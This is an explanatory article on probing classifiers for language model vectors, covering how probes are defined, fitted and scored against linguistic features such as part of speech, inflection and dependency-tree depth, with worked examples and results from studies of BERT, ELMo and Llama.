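# Probing language model representations: how a probe relates vector geometry to a linguistic feature

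## Language model vectors, linguistic features and the idea of a probe

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a linguistic feature of a text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, using only the internal vectors of a trained language model. If the probe is accurate on sentences it was not trained on, the vectors carry information about the feature. The kind of probe that succeeds also gives some idea of how the vectors encode that information.

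A language model is trained to predict words in raw text, and nobody programs grammar into it. Training produces a very large collection of numerical weights, with no parse tree or list of nouns to look up. Researchers can still test the model's behaviour. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) describes a test that puts plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, then checks whether the model gives the singular verb form the higher probability. Probing instead examines the vectors that the model computes on the way to its output.

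### From a sentence to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several sub-word tokens. During training, the model learns a table that gives each token a starting vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The starting vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs one new vector per token.

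Nearly all current models are transformers, in which a layer makes two additions to each token's vector. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attention}(x^{l})$$

$$x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The attention part assigns a weight to each available position and adds the weighted sum of their transformed vectors, which brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Over successive layers, a token's vector comes to include information from the rest of the sentence. The vector at a given layer is the token's *representation* at that layer.

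Probing studies often use two models from 2018, ELMo and BERT. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which runs two recurrent layers over the sentence in both directions and produces three vectors per token, counting the input. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a transformer trained to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. A ten-token sentence therefore gives 120 vectors in the smaller BERT, plus the ten input vectors.

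Today's large models, such as Llama and Qwen, are mostly decoders, which predict the next token and pass information to each position only from its left. In *The chef was tired*, a decoder computes the same vector for *chef* whatever word comes next, so of the two words' vectors, only the one for *was* can give a probe evidence of the actual link between *chef* and *was*. In BERT, each position receives information from both sides, so either vector can carry that evidence.

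Linguistic labels apply to words, but a language model produces a vector for each token, so a word split into several tokens needs a single vector that combines theirs. Most studies average the token vectors, including *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) and *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026). *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) credits the practice to *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), which looked for syntax trees in the distances between word vectors.

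Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, instead keep only the vector of a word's last piece, because earlier work locates the meaning of the whole word there. In a decoder, this is also the only piece whose vector is computed from the entire word. They list this choice as a limitation, and it probably does some harm. In a side experiment, they used starting vectors to solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and accuracy was markedly higher for words with a single vector of their own than for words whose vectors were averaged from pieces.

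### Static and contextual vectors

Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector, called a *static* vector. The noun *play* therefore has the same vector in a theatre review and a baseball report. Peters and colleagues found that its nearest neighbours in GloVe were words like *game*, *players* and *football*. ELMo computes a *contextual* vector for the word from the whole sentence. The nearest match for a sentence about a Broadway play was another sentence about actors in a play, and the nearest match for a sentence about a fielder's play was another sentence about sport.

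*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures how much a word's vector depends on context by comparing the word's vectors in different sentences. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a word's vectors became less similar to each other in higher layers. On average, the best single static vector accounted for under 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. The vectors for words like *the* and *of* were among those that varied most, even though these words have few distinct meanings, so context affects more than which dictionary sense a vector represents. Researchers use the input layer, usually numbered 0, as a baseline because its vectors do not yet include information from neighbouring words.

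### Directions, distances and maps

The terms for describing how vectors are arranged come from ordinary geometry, and two dimensions are enough to explain them. If each of a model's vectors had only two numbers, every word would be a point on graph paper. For example, *dog* might be at (1, 4), *dogs* at (3, 4), *cat* at (1, 1) and *cats* at (3, 1).

On this sheet, moving right leads from singular to plural for every animal, so left-to-right is the *direction* for number. A vertical line at 2 separates the singular words from the plural ones. A direction does not have to follow an axis. If the points are rotated by 45 degrees while the axes stay fixed, a slanted direction still separates the two groups, and a word's position along it is a weighted sum of both its coordinates.

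*Distance* is the length of the straight line between two dots: 2 from *dog* to *dogs*, 3 from *dog* to *cat*, and about 3.6 from *dog* to *cats*. A *linear map* computes each new coordinate as a weighted sum of the old ones. It can rotate, stretch or flatten the sheet, but it cannot bend it. One such map keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. It puts *dog* and *cat* on one spot and *dogs* and *cats* on another, 2 away. Distance now depends only on grammatical number, no longer on the kind of animal as well. All four words lie on one line, which is a *subspace*, a flat region through the zero point with fewer dimensions than the whole. Chen and Chin likewise use a linear map to reduce each model's long word vectors to 64 numbers, and they measure distances between the shorter vectors.

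Ethayarajh found that word vectors occupy a narrow cone in almost every layer, and that in GPT-2's last layer the vectors of two randomly chosen words point in nearly the same direction. A high raw similarity between two vectors means little by itself, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random word pairs before comparing layers.

### The features, and who supplies the labels

In the sentence *The dog chased two cats*, each word has a part of speech, and the nouns have a grammatical number. Syntax also links the words to each other. In a *dependency tree*, every word except the root, the single word at the top, attaches to one other word, called its head.

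| Word | Part of speech | Number | Head | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | determiner | | dog | 2 |
| dog | noun | singular | chased | 1 |
| chased | verb | | none (root) | 0 |
| two | numeral | | cats | 2 |
| cats | noun | plural | chased | 1 |

*Tree depth* is the number of links between a word and the root. The root usually has depth 0 in this literature, but Li, Yin and Lin (2023) start at 1 in *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics*, so the same word's depth can differ by one between papers.

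*Tree distance* is the number of links on the path between two words. *Dog* and *chased* are at distance 1, *dog* and *cats* at 2, and *The* and *two* at 4. Words that are next to each other in a sentence can be further apart in the tree. *Chased* and *two* are adjacent, but the path between them goes through *cats* and has two links. The difference is larger in Hewitt's example, *The chef who went to the store was out of food*. *Store* comes directly before *was* but is four links away in the tree, while *chef*, which comes much earlier in the sentence, is one link away. A reader who took the nearest noun as the subject would conclude that the store was out of food.

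Distances and depths together determine the whole tree except the names of the relations. Two words are linked if the distance between them is 1, and the one with the smaller depth is the head.

The labels come from *treebanks*, collections of sentences that people have annotated by hand. The classic English treebank is the Penn Treebank, which includes Wall Street Journal articles. Many recent studies use Universal Dependencies, a common annotation scheme for many languages. Its English Web Treebank has 16,622 sentences and 254,820 words from blogs, online journals and informative websites. Diego-Simón and colleagues dropped sentences that contained web or email addresses or whose words did not line up with the model's tokens, which left 11,827 for training, 1,851 for validation and 1,869 for testing. Annotators follow conventions, some of which linguists dispute, and Chen and Chin stress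 that Universal Dependencies is an annotation standard and not a theory of grammar. A probe trained on its trees therefore learns to predict syntactic structure as those particular conventions define it.

### One study from start to finish

Li and Subramani studied where language models encode a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on) and its lexeme, the dictionary word that forms such as *walk* and *walked* share. They covered 25 models and six languages.

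1. Take annotated sentences from GUM, an English treebank in the Universal Dependencies collection.
2. Run each complete sentence through a *frozen* model, one whose weights stay exactly as training left them.
3. At every layer, store the vector for the target word.
4. Attach the word's label, for example "plural".
5. Split the labelled vectors into a training, a validation and a test part.
6. Fit a small model to the training part, then score it on the test part.
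7. Repeat for every layer and every language model.

The small model in step 6 was, in its simplest form, a ridge regression. Stack the training vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and write the labels as a matrix $Y$ with a 1 in the column of the right category and 0 elsewhere. The weights then come out of one formula:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $\lambda$ discourages large weights. Li and Subramani set $\lambda$ to 0.01. Multiplying a new vector by $W$ gives a score for each category, and the probe predicts the category with the highest score.

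Step 5 is included because a probe with hundreds of weights per category can fit chance patterns in its training examples. Checking the probe on *held-out* data, which were not used to fit it, reveals this. The validation part is used to choose settings, so that the test part can be kept for the final evaluation.

These are the test accuracies, in per cent, for the oldest kind of model in the study and one of the newer ones. Depth runs from the bottom layer to the top.

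| Model | Feature | 0% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | inflection | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| BERT Base | lexeme | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | lexeme | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

Inflection stays easy to predict at every layer, while the lexeme gets harder to predict in higher layers, much more so in BERT than in Llama. In the lowest layer, shown in the first column, the vectors contain little or no context, yet the probe already gets inflection right more than 90% of the time. This is expected, since the form *dogs* is almost enough to show that the word is plural. Context adds about four points in BERT and six in Llama. Li and Subramani suggest that lexeme scores fall because the models move away from word identity as their vectors become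 more contextual. They add that there are far more lexemes than inflections to choose from and that rare words cause many of the errors, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the gap between lexeme and inflection scores.

Researchers repeat the probe at each layer because different features are easiest to detect at different layers. Peters and colleagues saw this in ELMo. A linear classifier for part of speech reached 97.3% on the first recurrent layer and 96.8% on the second, close to the 97.8% of the best purpose-built tagger they list. The second layer was better for telling word senses apart with a nearest-neighbour method, scoring 69.0 against 67.4 for the first. Repeating the probe also takes little compute, because the language model only has to run, not train. Chen and Chin fitted and evaluated their probes for 13 models in under two hours on a single graphics processor.

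### Where the method came from

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the idea of a probe to neuroscience. They cite brain-imaging studies such as Cox and Savoy (2003) and Kamitani and Tong (2005), which trained classifiers to identify what a person was seeing from their brain activity. Mitchell and colleagues (2008) did the reverse and predicted brain activity from the meanings of nouns.

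*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, as probably the first probing studies in language research. They predicted grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors. Until then, researchers had mostly judged word vectors by whether they improved a larger application, which reveals little about what the vectors contain. In 2016 several groups independently fitted classifiers to the inner layers of neural networks. Some studied sentence vectors or translation systems, while Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, studied image recognition and introduced the term "probe". They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier in deeper layers, and they attributed this to training, which requires such separation at the last layer.

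Language models are trained to predict words, and this task doesn't explicitly require them to encode part of speech or number. After ELMo and BERT appeared in 2018, researchers mainly studied their contextual vectors, and within a year Hewitt and Manning had searched them for whole syntax trees. Newer work has moved on to decoders. The 13 models in Chen and Chin's study have between 1 and 27 billion parameters, compared with 110 million in the smaller version of BERT.

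## How a probe is defined: functions, a target feature and a measure of error

To set up a probing study, a researcher chooses a feature to predict, a range of functions that may do the predicting, and a rule for counting mistakes. Li, Yin and Lin (2023), in *Rethinking the Construction of Effective Metrics*, turn these choices into a definition. For them a probe is a triple $(F, E, Y)$:

- $Y$ is the *target feature*, such as the depth of a word in its dependency tree.
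- $F$ is the *function family*. Each function $f$ in it takes a vector and returns a predicted value of the feature.
- $E$ is the *error measure*. It gives a number for how far a predicted value lies from the true one, with 0 for a perfect prediction.

Fitting the probe means searching $F$ for the function with the smallest average error. If $h(w)$ is the model's vector for word $w$, $y(w)$ is the word's true feature value and there are $N$ words, the search is for

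$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{w} E\big(f(h(w)),\, y(w)\big)$$

where "arg min" stands for the member of $F$ that makes the expression smallest.

### An example with three words

For example, an imaginary model might represent each word in the sentence *Dogs chase cats* as a vector of two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The target feature is the word's depth, counted from 1 at the root as Li and colleagues do. The measure of error is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and true depths, averaged over the words.

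| Word | Vector | True depth | Prediction $1 \cdot h_1$ | Prediction $\frac{3}{7} \cdot h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chase | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 1.29 |
| Dogs | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.43 |
| cats | (2, 5) | 2 | 2 | 2.14 |

Suppose $F$ contains every function of the form $c \cdot h_1$, one for each number $c$. At $c = 1$ all three predictions are exact and the error is 0. Now suppose that $F$ contains the functions $c \cdot h_2$ instead. The error is

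$$\frac{(3c-1)^2 + (c-2)^2 + (5c-2)^2}{3}$$

which is smallest where $35c = 15$, so at $c = 3/7$. The error there is 6/7, or about 0.857, and no other $c$ does better. The vectors, the depths and the error measure are the same in both cases. A researcher who tried only the $h_2$ family might well decide that these vectors hold no usable information about depth, although the first coordinate simply is the depth.

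According to Li and colleagues, $F$ limits which geometric constraints the probe can find, and $E$ determines which geometry counts as good. The $h_1$ family can only find a depth that grows in proportion to a word's position along the horizontal axis. The family of all weighted sums $a h_1 + b h_2$ covers both axes, but its best member is still $h_1$ alone. Curved functions can find more. The formula $1 + (h_2 - 3)^2/4$ gets all three depths right from the second coordinate, but this means very little, because some parabola would have fitted any three depths here.

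If we keep the $h_2$ family but change $E$ from squared error to absolute error, which is the size of each miss, the best $c$ is 2/5 instead of 3/7. The predictions become 1.2 for *chase*, 0.4 for *Dogs* and exactly 2 for *cats*. Squaring gives the large miss on *Dogs* more weight, so the squared-error fit has a slightly smaller miss there and larger misses on the other two words.

### From the smallest error to a score for the model

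The smallest error can serve as a score for the language model itself. Li and colleagues write $M(W)$ for the vectors that model $M$ computes for sentence $W$. In slightly simplified notation, their score is

$$\text{score}(M) = \min_{f \in F} \; \text{average over sentences } W \text{ of } E\big(f(M(W)),\, Y(W)\big)$$

A lower score is better. The minimum is outside the average, so a single function has to work for every sentence. A probe fitted separately to each sentence would succeed on nearly any feature. For example, a sentence of 20 words gives 20 vectors, and if each vector has 1,024 numbers, some weighted sum of those numbers will almost always match any 20 depths.

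The formula averages over all the sentences that the rules of the language can generate. Nobody can collect them all, so the published number is an estimate from held-out treebank sentences. Li and colleagues chose to average over the words within each sentence and then across sentences, so a word in a five-word sentence has five times the weight of a word in a 25-word sentence.

For the larger BERT, Li and colleagues found the smallest depth error at layer 16 of 24, while the input vectors and those of layer 1 had nearly the same score. Such comparisons work because the functions, target feature and measure of error stay fixed and only the vectors change. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers can also use one fixed family of functions to compare parts of a layer, such as its attention and feed-forward outputs.

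Comparing whole models requires summarizing each model's layer scores in a few numbers. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the average accuracy over layers, the highest accuracy, the layer where it occurs, and a "center of mass", which is the average layer number weighted by accuracy. The center of mass changes rather little as accuracy varies between layers. If layers 0, 1 and 2 scored 60, 80 and 70 percent, it would be 1.05, almost exactly the middle layer.

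A raw error also needs a baseline for comparison. In the three-word example, a function that ignores the vectors and always answers 5/3, the average depth, has a mean squared error of 2/9, or about 0.222. This is well below the 0.857 of the best $h_2$ function. A common score for numeric features, $R^2$, includes this comparison. It is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of the constant answer. The $h_1$ function scores 1, and the best $h_2$ function scores about −2.9, far below the constant answer's score of 0.

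Now round the $h_2$ predictions to whole numbers. They become 1, 0 and 2, and two of the three words are right. An accuracy of 67 per cent sounds like partial success, for the same function on the same vectors. (Answering 2 every time also gets two words right.)

### How other definitions differ

Before the triple was introduced, the 2019 post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* described a probe as a family of functions from which labelled data select the best member. Hewitt concludes there that a probe can show only whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form that the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it. The post's formula for the error subtracts the predicted distance from the true one but mistakenly omits the absolute value, which the published paper includes. An error measure must be lowest when the prediction matches the true value. Under the post's formula,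 larger predictions would keep lowering the error below zero, so no function would be best.

Li and colleagues base their definition on one from Ivanova and colleagues, who define a probe as a supervised model trained to find the best mapping between a system's activations and a set of features, under constraints on the mapping's form. Belinkov starts from the whole experiment. The three accounts correspond as follows.

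| Part | Li and colleagues | Ivanova and colleagues | Belinkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | $M$ | the system | $f$, the original model |
| Vectors | $M(W)$ | $X$ | $f_l(x)$, at layer $l$ |
| Allowed functions | the set $F$ | constraints on the mapping $F$ | the choice of classifier $g$ |
| Feature | $Y$ | $Y$ | $z$ |
| Quality of fit | $E$ | "best", not specified | a performance measure, such as accuracy |
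| Data | all sentences of the language | stimuli $I$ | original dataset and probing dataset |

Notation differs between these papers. $F$ is a set of functions in one and a single mapping in another, and Belinkov uses $f$ for the language model, not the probe.

Ivanova and colleagues add the condition that the features must be defined independently of the system. A treebank's depths meet this condition because annotators assigned them without looking at any model's vectors. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a ridge regression that predicts, from a model's internal vectors, the probability that the same model gives to a token. This is sensible to measure, but it falls outside the definition of a probe because the model computes the probability from those same vectors. For the same reason, a good fit near the top layer would not be very surprising.

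In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) define a probe more broadly than the triple of functions, target feature and error measure, by allowing a mapping from features to vectors as well as from vectors to features. They defend this usage against what they call the narrow sense, a classifier from vectors to a property, for which they cite Belinkov. They also object to the word "classifier", since many features are not classes.

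In Belinkov's account, a probe's performance depends on the probing classifier, the probing dataset, the original model and the original model's training dataset. The triple leaves out the last of these, although two language models usually differ in their training text as well as their architecture, and either could cause a difference between their scores. Belinkov cites one experiment that varied the training data and found that models needed less text to encode syntax and meaning than to encode commonsense knowledge. The probing dataset also affects the scores, and Belinkov notes that hardly anyone had studied the effect of its size and composition.

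The triple is the more useful definition for studying the geometry of a given set of vectors, because it specifies the functions a probe may use, the target feature and how error is measured. Belinkov's list is a safer guide when making a claim about a kind of model.

### Classes, numbers and pairs of words

The target feature largely determines what the functions return and which error measures make sense.

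Part of speech is a *class*. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, predict the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank with a linear probe:

$$\text{probabilities} = \text{softmax}(A h + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights per tag, so $Ah + b$ is a list of 45 scores. For ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers, that makes 46,080 weights plus 45 constants. The softmax turns the scores $s_1, s_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

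$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With only three tags, scores of 2 for noun, 1 for verb and 0 for adjective give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual error measure is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true tag. Here it is about 0.41 if the word is a noun, 1.41 if it is a verb and 2.41 if it is an adjective.

Cross-entropy has a statistical justification. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) treats the probe as a function from a vector to a distribution over labels, and multiplies the probabilities of the true labels to get the likelihood of the whole dataset. The negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the cross-entropies, so the function with the lowest cross-entropy makes the annotators' labels most probable. The ridge regression that Li and Subramani used for inflection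 instead applies squared error to columns of ones and zeros.

Researchers fit probes with cross-entropy but mostly report accuracy, and the two measures can rank probes differently. A probe that gives every true tag a probability of 0.51 has the same perfect accuracy as one that gives it 0.99, but the first has a cross-entropy of 0.67 and the second 0.01.

For a numeric feature such as depth, the usual measures of error are squared and absolute error. Li and colleagues square the difference between predicted and true depth. They adapt their probe from Hewitt and Manning, who use the absolute difference when they fit tree distances. Shen and colleagues fit classifiers to class labels and ridge regressions to numbers in the same study. Their numeric features include a word's depth and position, the depth of the whole tree and the length of the sentence.

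Syntax also relates *pairs of words*, and a probe can treat such a relation as a choice or as a quantity. Hewitt and Liang treat it as a choice of each word's head. For each word, their probe scores every position in the sentence and applies the softmax across positions, so the "classes" are the words that could be the head, and their number changes with the length of the sentence. In the simplest version, the score for word $j$ as the head of word $i$ is $h_j^\top A h_i$ plus a constant. The probe selects each word's head independently, so the result need not be a tree. For example, it may select *chased* as the head of *dog* and *dog* as the head of *chased*.

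Hewitt and Manning treat the relation between two words as a quantity, their tree distance. One reason they give is that annotation schemes assign heads differently. In *went to the store*, one convention attaches *store* to *went* and *to* to *store*, while another attaches *to* to *went* and *store* to *to*. Many heads differ between the two conventions, but the distances shift by only one link. A sentence of $n$ words has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, 45 for ten words and 190 for twenty, so they divide each sentence's total error by the square of its length to stop long sentences from dominating.

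To score the probe, researchers build a *minimum spanning tree* from the predicted distances, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They then count the share of true links it contains, called the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) still scores its probes this way, and adds a separate share for each grammatical relation, such as subject or object. The probe never receives the names of the relations in training, so the separate shares indicate how easily each relation can be read from the vectors. A single overall percentage would hide the differences between relations.

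### What "metric" means in these papers

Li and colleagues call $E$ a metric. In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical things, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going straight from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Absolute error meets all these conditions. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* that tree distance does too.

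Squared error does not satisfy the triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared differences for the two steps through 1 add up to only 2. Cross-entropy is even less like a distance, because it compares a list of probabilities with a single label. Both can still be used to find the best function, since that only requires an error that is lowest at the truth and grows as predictions get worse.

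The looser usage is more confusing when "metric" also means the final score. Li and colleagues use the word for the minimum error of a whole model, and Hall Maudslay and colleagues use it for UUAS. Readers therefore have to check whether "the metric" of a probe means the error used to select the function or the number in the results table.

### Why a score belongs to the whole combination

Hall Maudslay and colleagues ran essentially the same test as the artificial three-word example on a real model, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and treebanks in nine languages. They kept Hewitt and Manning's function family, in which a linear map followed by a distance gives a number for each pair of words, and changed only the error used for fitting. Hewitt and Manning's error compares every predicted distance with the true one. The alternative, borrowed from an older method for training parsers,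 adds up the predicted distances along the true tree and subtracts the total of the minimum spanning tree. This error is zero when the two trees coincide.

The sentence *She saw two cats* shows the difference. Its tree is a chain from *She* to *saw* to *cats* to *two*. If a function predicts a distance of 3 for each of the three linked pairs and 6 for each of the other three, the minimum spanning tree is the true tree, so the parser's error is 0. But the true distances are 1, 2 and 3, so the absolute errors add up to 17, and the predictions don't show that *She* and *two* are the furthest apart. Predicting smaller distances for linked pairs than for the others is enough to make the parser's error 0, but Hewitt and Manning's error depends on the exact value of every distance.

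The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. But the structural probe did better in all nine on the rank correlation between predicted and true distances, which measures whether the pairs are in the right order. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues turned the predictions into trees and measured distances along those trees, the average gap in correlation shrank to 0.0006.

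They tentatively prefer UUAS, partly because parsing researchers know it well. But Hewitt and Manning hypothesize that the vector space encodes the distance between every pair of words, and the correlation seems more relevant to that claim. Either way, BERT's vectors were identical throughout, so BERT alone cannot explain the 11.1-point difference.

Probe scores for different features also cannot be compared directly. Shen and colleagues used a speech model's vectors to predict who was speaking with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and which speech sound was being made with 70.3 per cent. They draw no conclusion about which feature matters more in the vectors, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes, and adjusting for the number of labels does not put the scores on one scale.

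Immer and colleagues accept that results are "inextricably bound to the choice of probe" and try to reduce this dependence. They score a representation and a probe as a pair, and choose the best linear or neural probe for each representation using a statistical criterion that penalises needless complexity. The best choice varied across 28 tasks. A linear probe was enough for random vectors, but BERT's vectors sometimes needed a neural one. This method makes comparisons between representations fairer because researchers no longer pick a single family arbitrarily. They still have to decide which families to consider and how strongly to favour simple functions within them.

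## Why analysing a fixed model differs from training one

Fitting a probe means searching a set of functions for the one with the smallest error, as any supervised learning program does. A part-of-speech tagger and a part-of-speech probe can share their sentences, labels, error measure and most of their code. Li and colleagues admit that their definition of a probe looks very much like a definition of learning, but they answer that the purposes differ. Learning aims to build a model that does a job. Many different models might do it, and the result is usually a black box. Researchers fit a probe to a model that already exists, to find out how that model's vectors relate to the rules of the language.

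A single command can separate analysing a model from training it, by stopping a probe's error from changing the model's weights. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers whose last layer computes $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$. They attached probes with the same formula to earlier layers and trained them to predict the same classes. In ordinary training, the error at the output travels back through the network and changes the weights of every layer. Alain and Bengio blocked the probes' errors from travelling back, so only each probe's own $W$ and $b$ changed. One of their networks, Inception v3, also has a side branch that, unlike the probes, helps train the main network.

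The table compares the two procedures for part of speech, using the smaller BERT model and the 45 Penn Treebank tags as labels. A linear probe for this task has 768 weights and one constant per tag, or 34,605 parameters in all.

| | Training BERT as a tagger | Fitting a linear probe to BERT |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | usually all 110 million weights | the probe's 34,605 numbers |
| What stays fixed | the sentences and their labels | those, and also BERT's weights and vectors |
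| Result | a tagger for new text | evidence about BERT's vectors |
| Success | high accuracy on new text, by any means | a score that baseline vectors do not reach |
| Failure | a reason to change the model, the data or the training | no good function found in this family, for these vectors |

The success row simplifies how probes are judged. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Someone building a tagger would compare the score with those of other taggers. A probing study needs a lower reference point, such as the same probe on static vectors, and preferably an upper one too. One way to get the upper one is to train a separate model on the task without restricting it to the frozen vectors, so a probing study can also use ordinary training as a point of comparison.

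*Excess Separability* (2026) describes a present consensus that a failed linear probe shows only that the feature is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the model. This is more cautious than some early work, which treated a low score as a sign that the model did not represent the feature. If the linear probe was fitted with cross-entropy, a low score cannot be due to training getting stuck in a false minimum, because the error has none, but it may still be due to too little training data.

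Studying a frozen model also limits what a researcher can conclude about how well it would perform after further training. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared two checkpoints, or saved training stages, of the language model OLMo. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same further training, with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. Mao and colleagues did not report probe scores for the checkpoints, so a probe might have detected the difference. Belinkov cites a more direct comparison of probing and training by Tamkin and colleagues (2020), who found that the features with high probe scores were not always the ones that mattered when they trained the whole model on the same task.

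### Observing behaviour and proposing an encoding

Researchers can also study a fixed model without fitting anything. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* calls this an *observational* study. The researcher runs the model on the task it was trained for, often with hand-made inputs, and checks for a particular behaviour, as in the test of singular and plural verbs. According to Hewitt, the advantage of an observational study is that it requires no hypothesis about how the model produces the behaviour.

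A *constructive* study needs a hypothesis about how the model encodes the feature. Probing is constructive because the choice of function family is such a hypothesis. Hewitt gives the example of a 2017 study of translation systems, in which Belinkov and colleagues proposed that a neural network with one hidden layer could extract a word's morphological features, such as number and tense, from its vector. If the proposal is right, the fitted function is evidence for it and can also be used to extract the feature.

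Hewitt concedes that a probing study answers only a "proxy question", whether a particular probe can extract the feature. For example, a model might encode grammatical number along a curve, which a linear probe would miss.

In the post, Hewitt applied a structural probe to four sentences with increasing numbers of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the subject and verb close together, which would explain how a model could choose the right verb form. Some of the trees were otherwise wrong, with *the* attached to a verb. Hewitt also notes that BERT had already received the correct verb in its input, so the test differed from one where the model has to choose the verb. The four sentences are an illustration, and Hewitt leaves a full study to others.

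Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, of 32 models, in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. They used BLiMP for the observational side, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs such as *The dogs bark* and *The dogs barks*. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. They fitted three kinds of syntactic probe for the constructive side and checked whether models with better probe scores also passed more pairs.

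On the whole, the probes' scores did not predict the models' accuracy on tests of grammar. The structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and under 1% on subject-verb agreement. Two of the probes did predict accuracy on the agreement of words like *himself* with their antecedents. But Agarwal and colleagues suspect a coincidence, because a control probe fitted to similarities between static word vectors, which involve no sentence structure, also correlated strongly with one of the BLiMP tasks. For some of the hardest test sets, they also compared results on single sentences. Whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, matched whether the model judged the sentence pair correctly only 40 to 60% of the time.

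Agarwal and colleagues conclude that behavioural tests remain the gold standard for syntactic knowledge. That seems right for claims about what a model can do. The result is less damaging to claims about the vectors, because a model may encode a syntax tree without using it to select verbs. But it does mean that researchers should not substitute a probe score for a behavioural test.

### Five goals and the probe that suits each

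Ivanova and colleagues distinguish five aims of analysis and argue that researchers should choose a probe's design to fit the aim. They consider two design choices. The first is direction, meaning whether the probe is a *decoder*, which predicts features from vectors, or an *encoder*, which predicts vectors from features. The second is expressivity, or how wide a range of functions the researcher lets the probe use.

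| Goal | What the researcher wants to know | Direction | Allowed functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature predictability | Can anything predict the feature from the vectors? | decoder | no limit |
| Comparing feature sets | Which set of features accounts better for the vectors? | preferably encoder | no limit in principle, but the sets must be comparable |
| Guiding interventions | Which units or patterns should an experiment alter? | either | no limit in principle |
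| Feature usability | Could later parts of the model easily extract the feature? | decoder | those that later parts could plausibly compute |
| Emergent structure | In what form do the vectors represent the feature? | usually decoder | a simple form, which is itself the hypothesis |

Studies that look for object sizes in the vectors of text-only models aim to find out whether the vectors contain this information at all. A positive result is interesting however the vectors are arranged.

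For the second goal, a decoder can mislead because it may recover a feature that accounts for very little of the variation in the vectors. Shen and colleagues trained a speech model to identify speakers and found that a decoder could still recover the speech sounds from its top layers with fair accuracy. They then fitted an encoder that predicted the vectors from all the features together, and left out one group of features at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. Leaving out the speech sounds made almost no difference, but without speaker identity the encoder could explain hardly any of the variation.

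In BERT, the same method gave more weight to word identity and meaning than to syntactic labels, although leaving out either made the prediction worse. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings depend on how rich each group of features is. In an extreme example from Ivanova and colleagues, a list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict the vectors better than syntactic labels do, but would explain very little.

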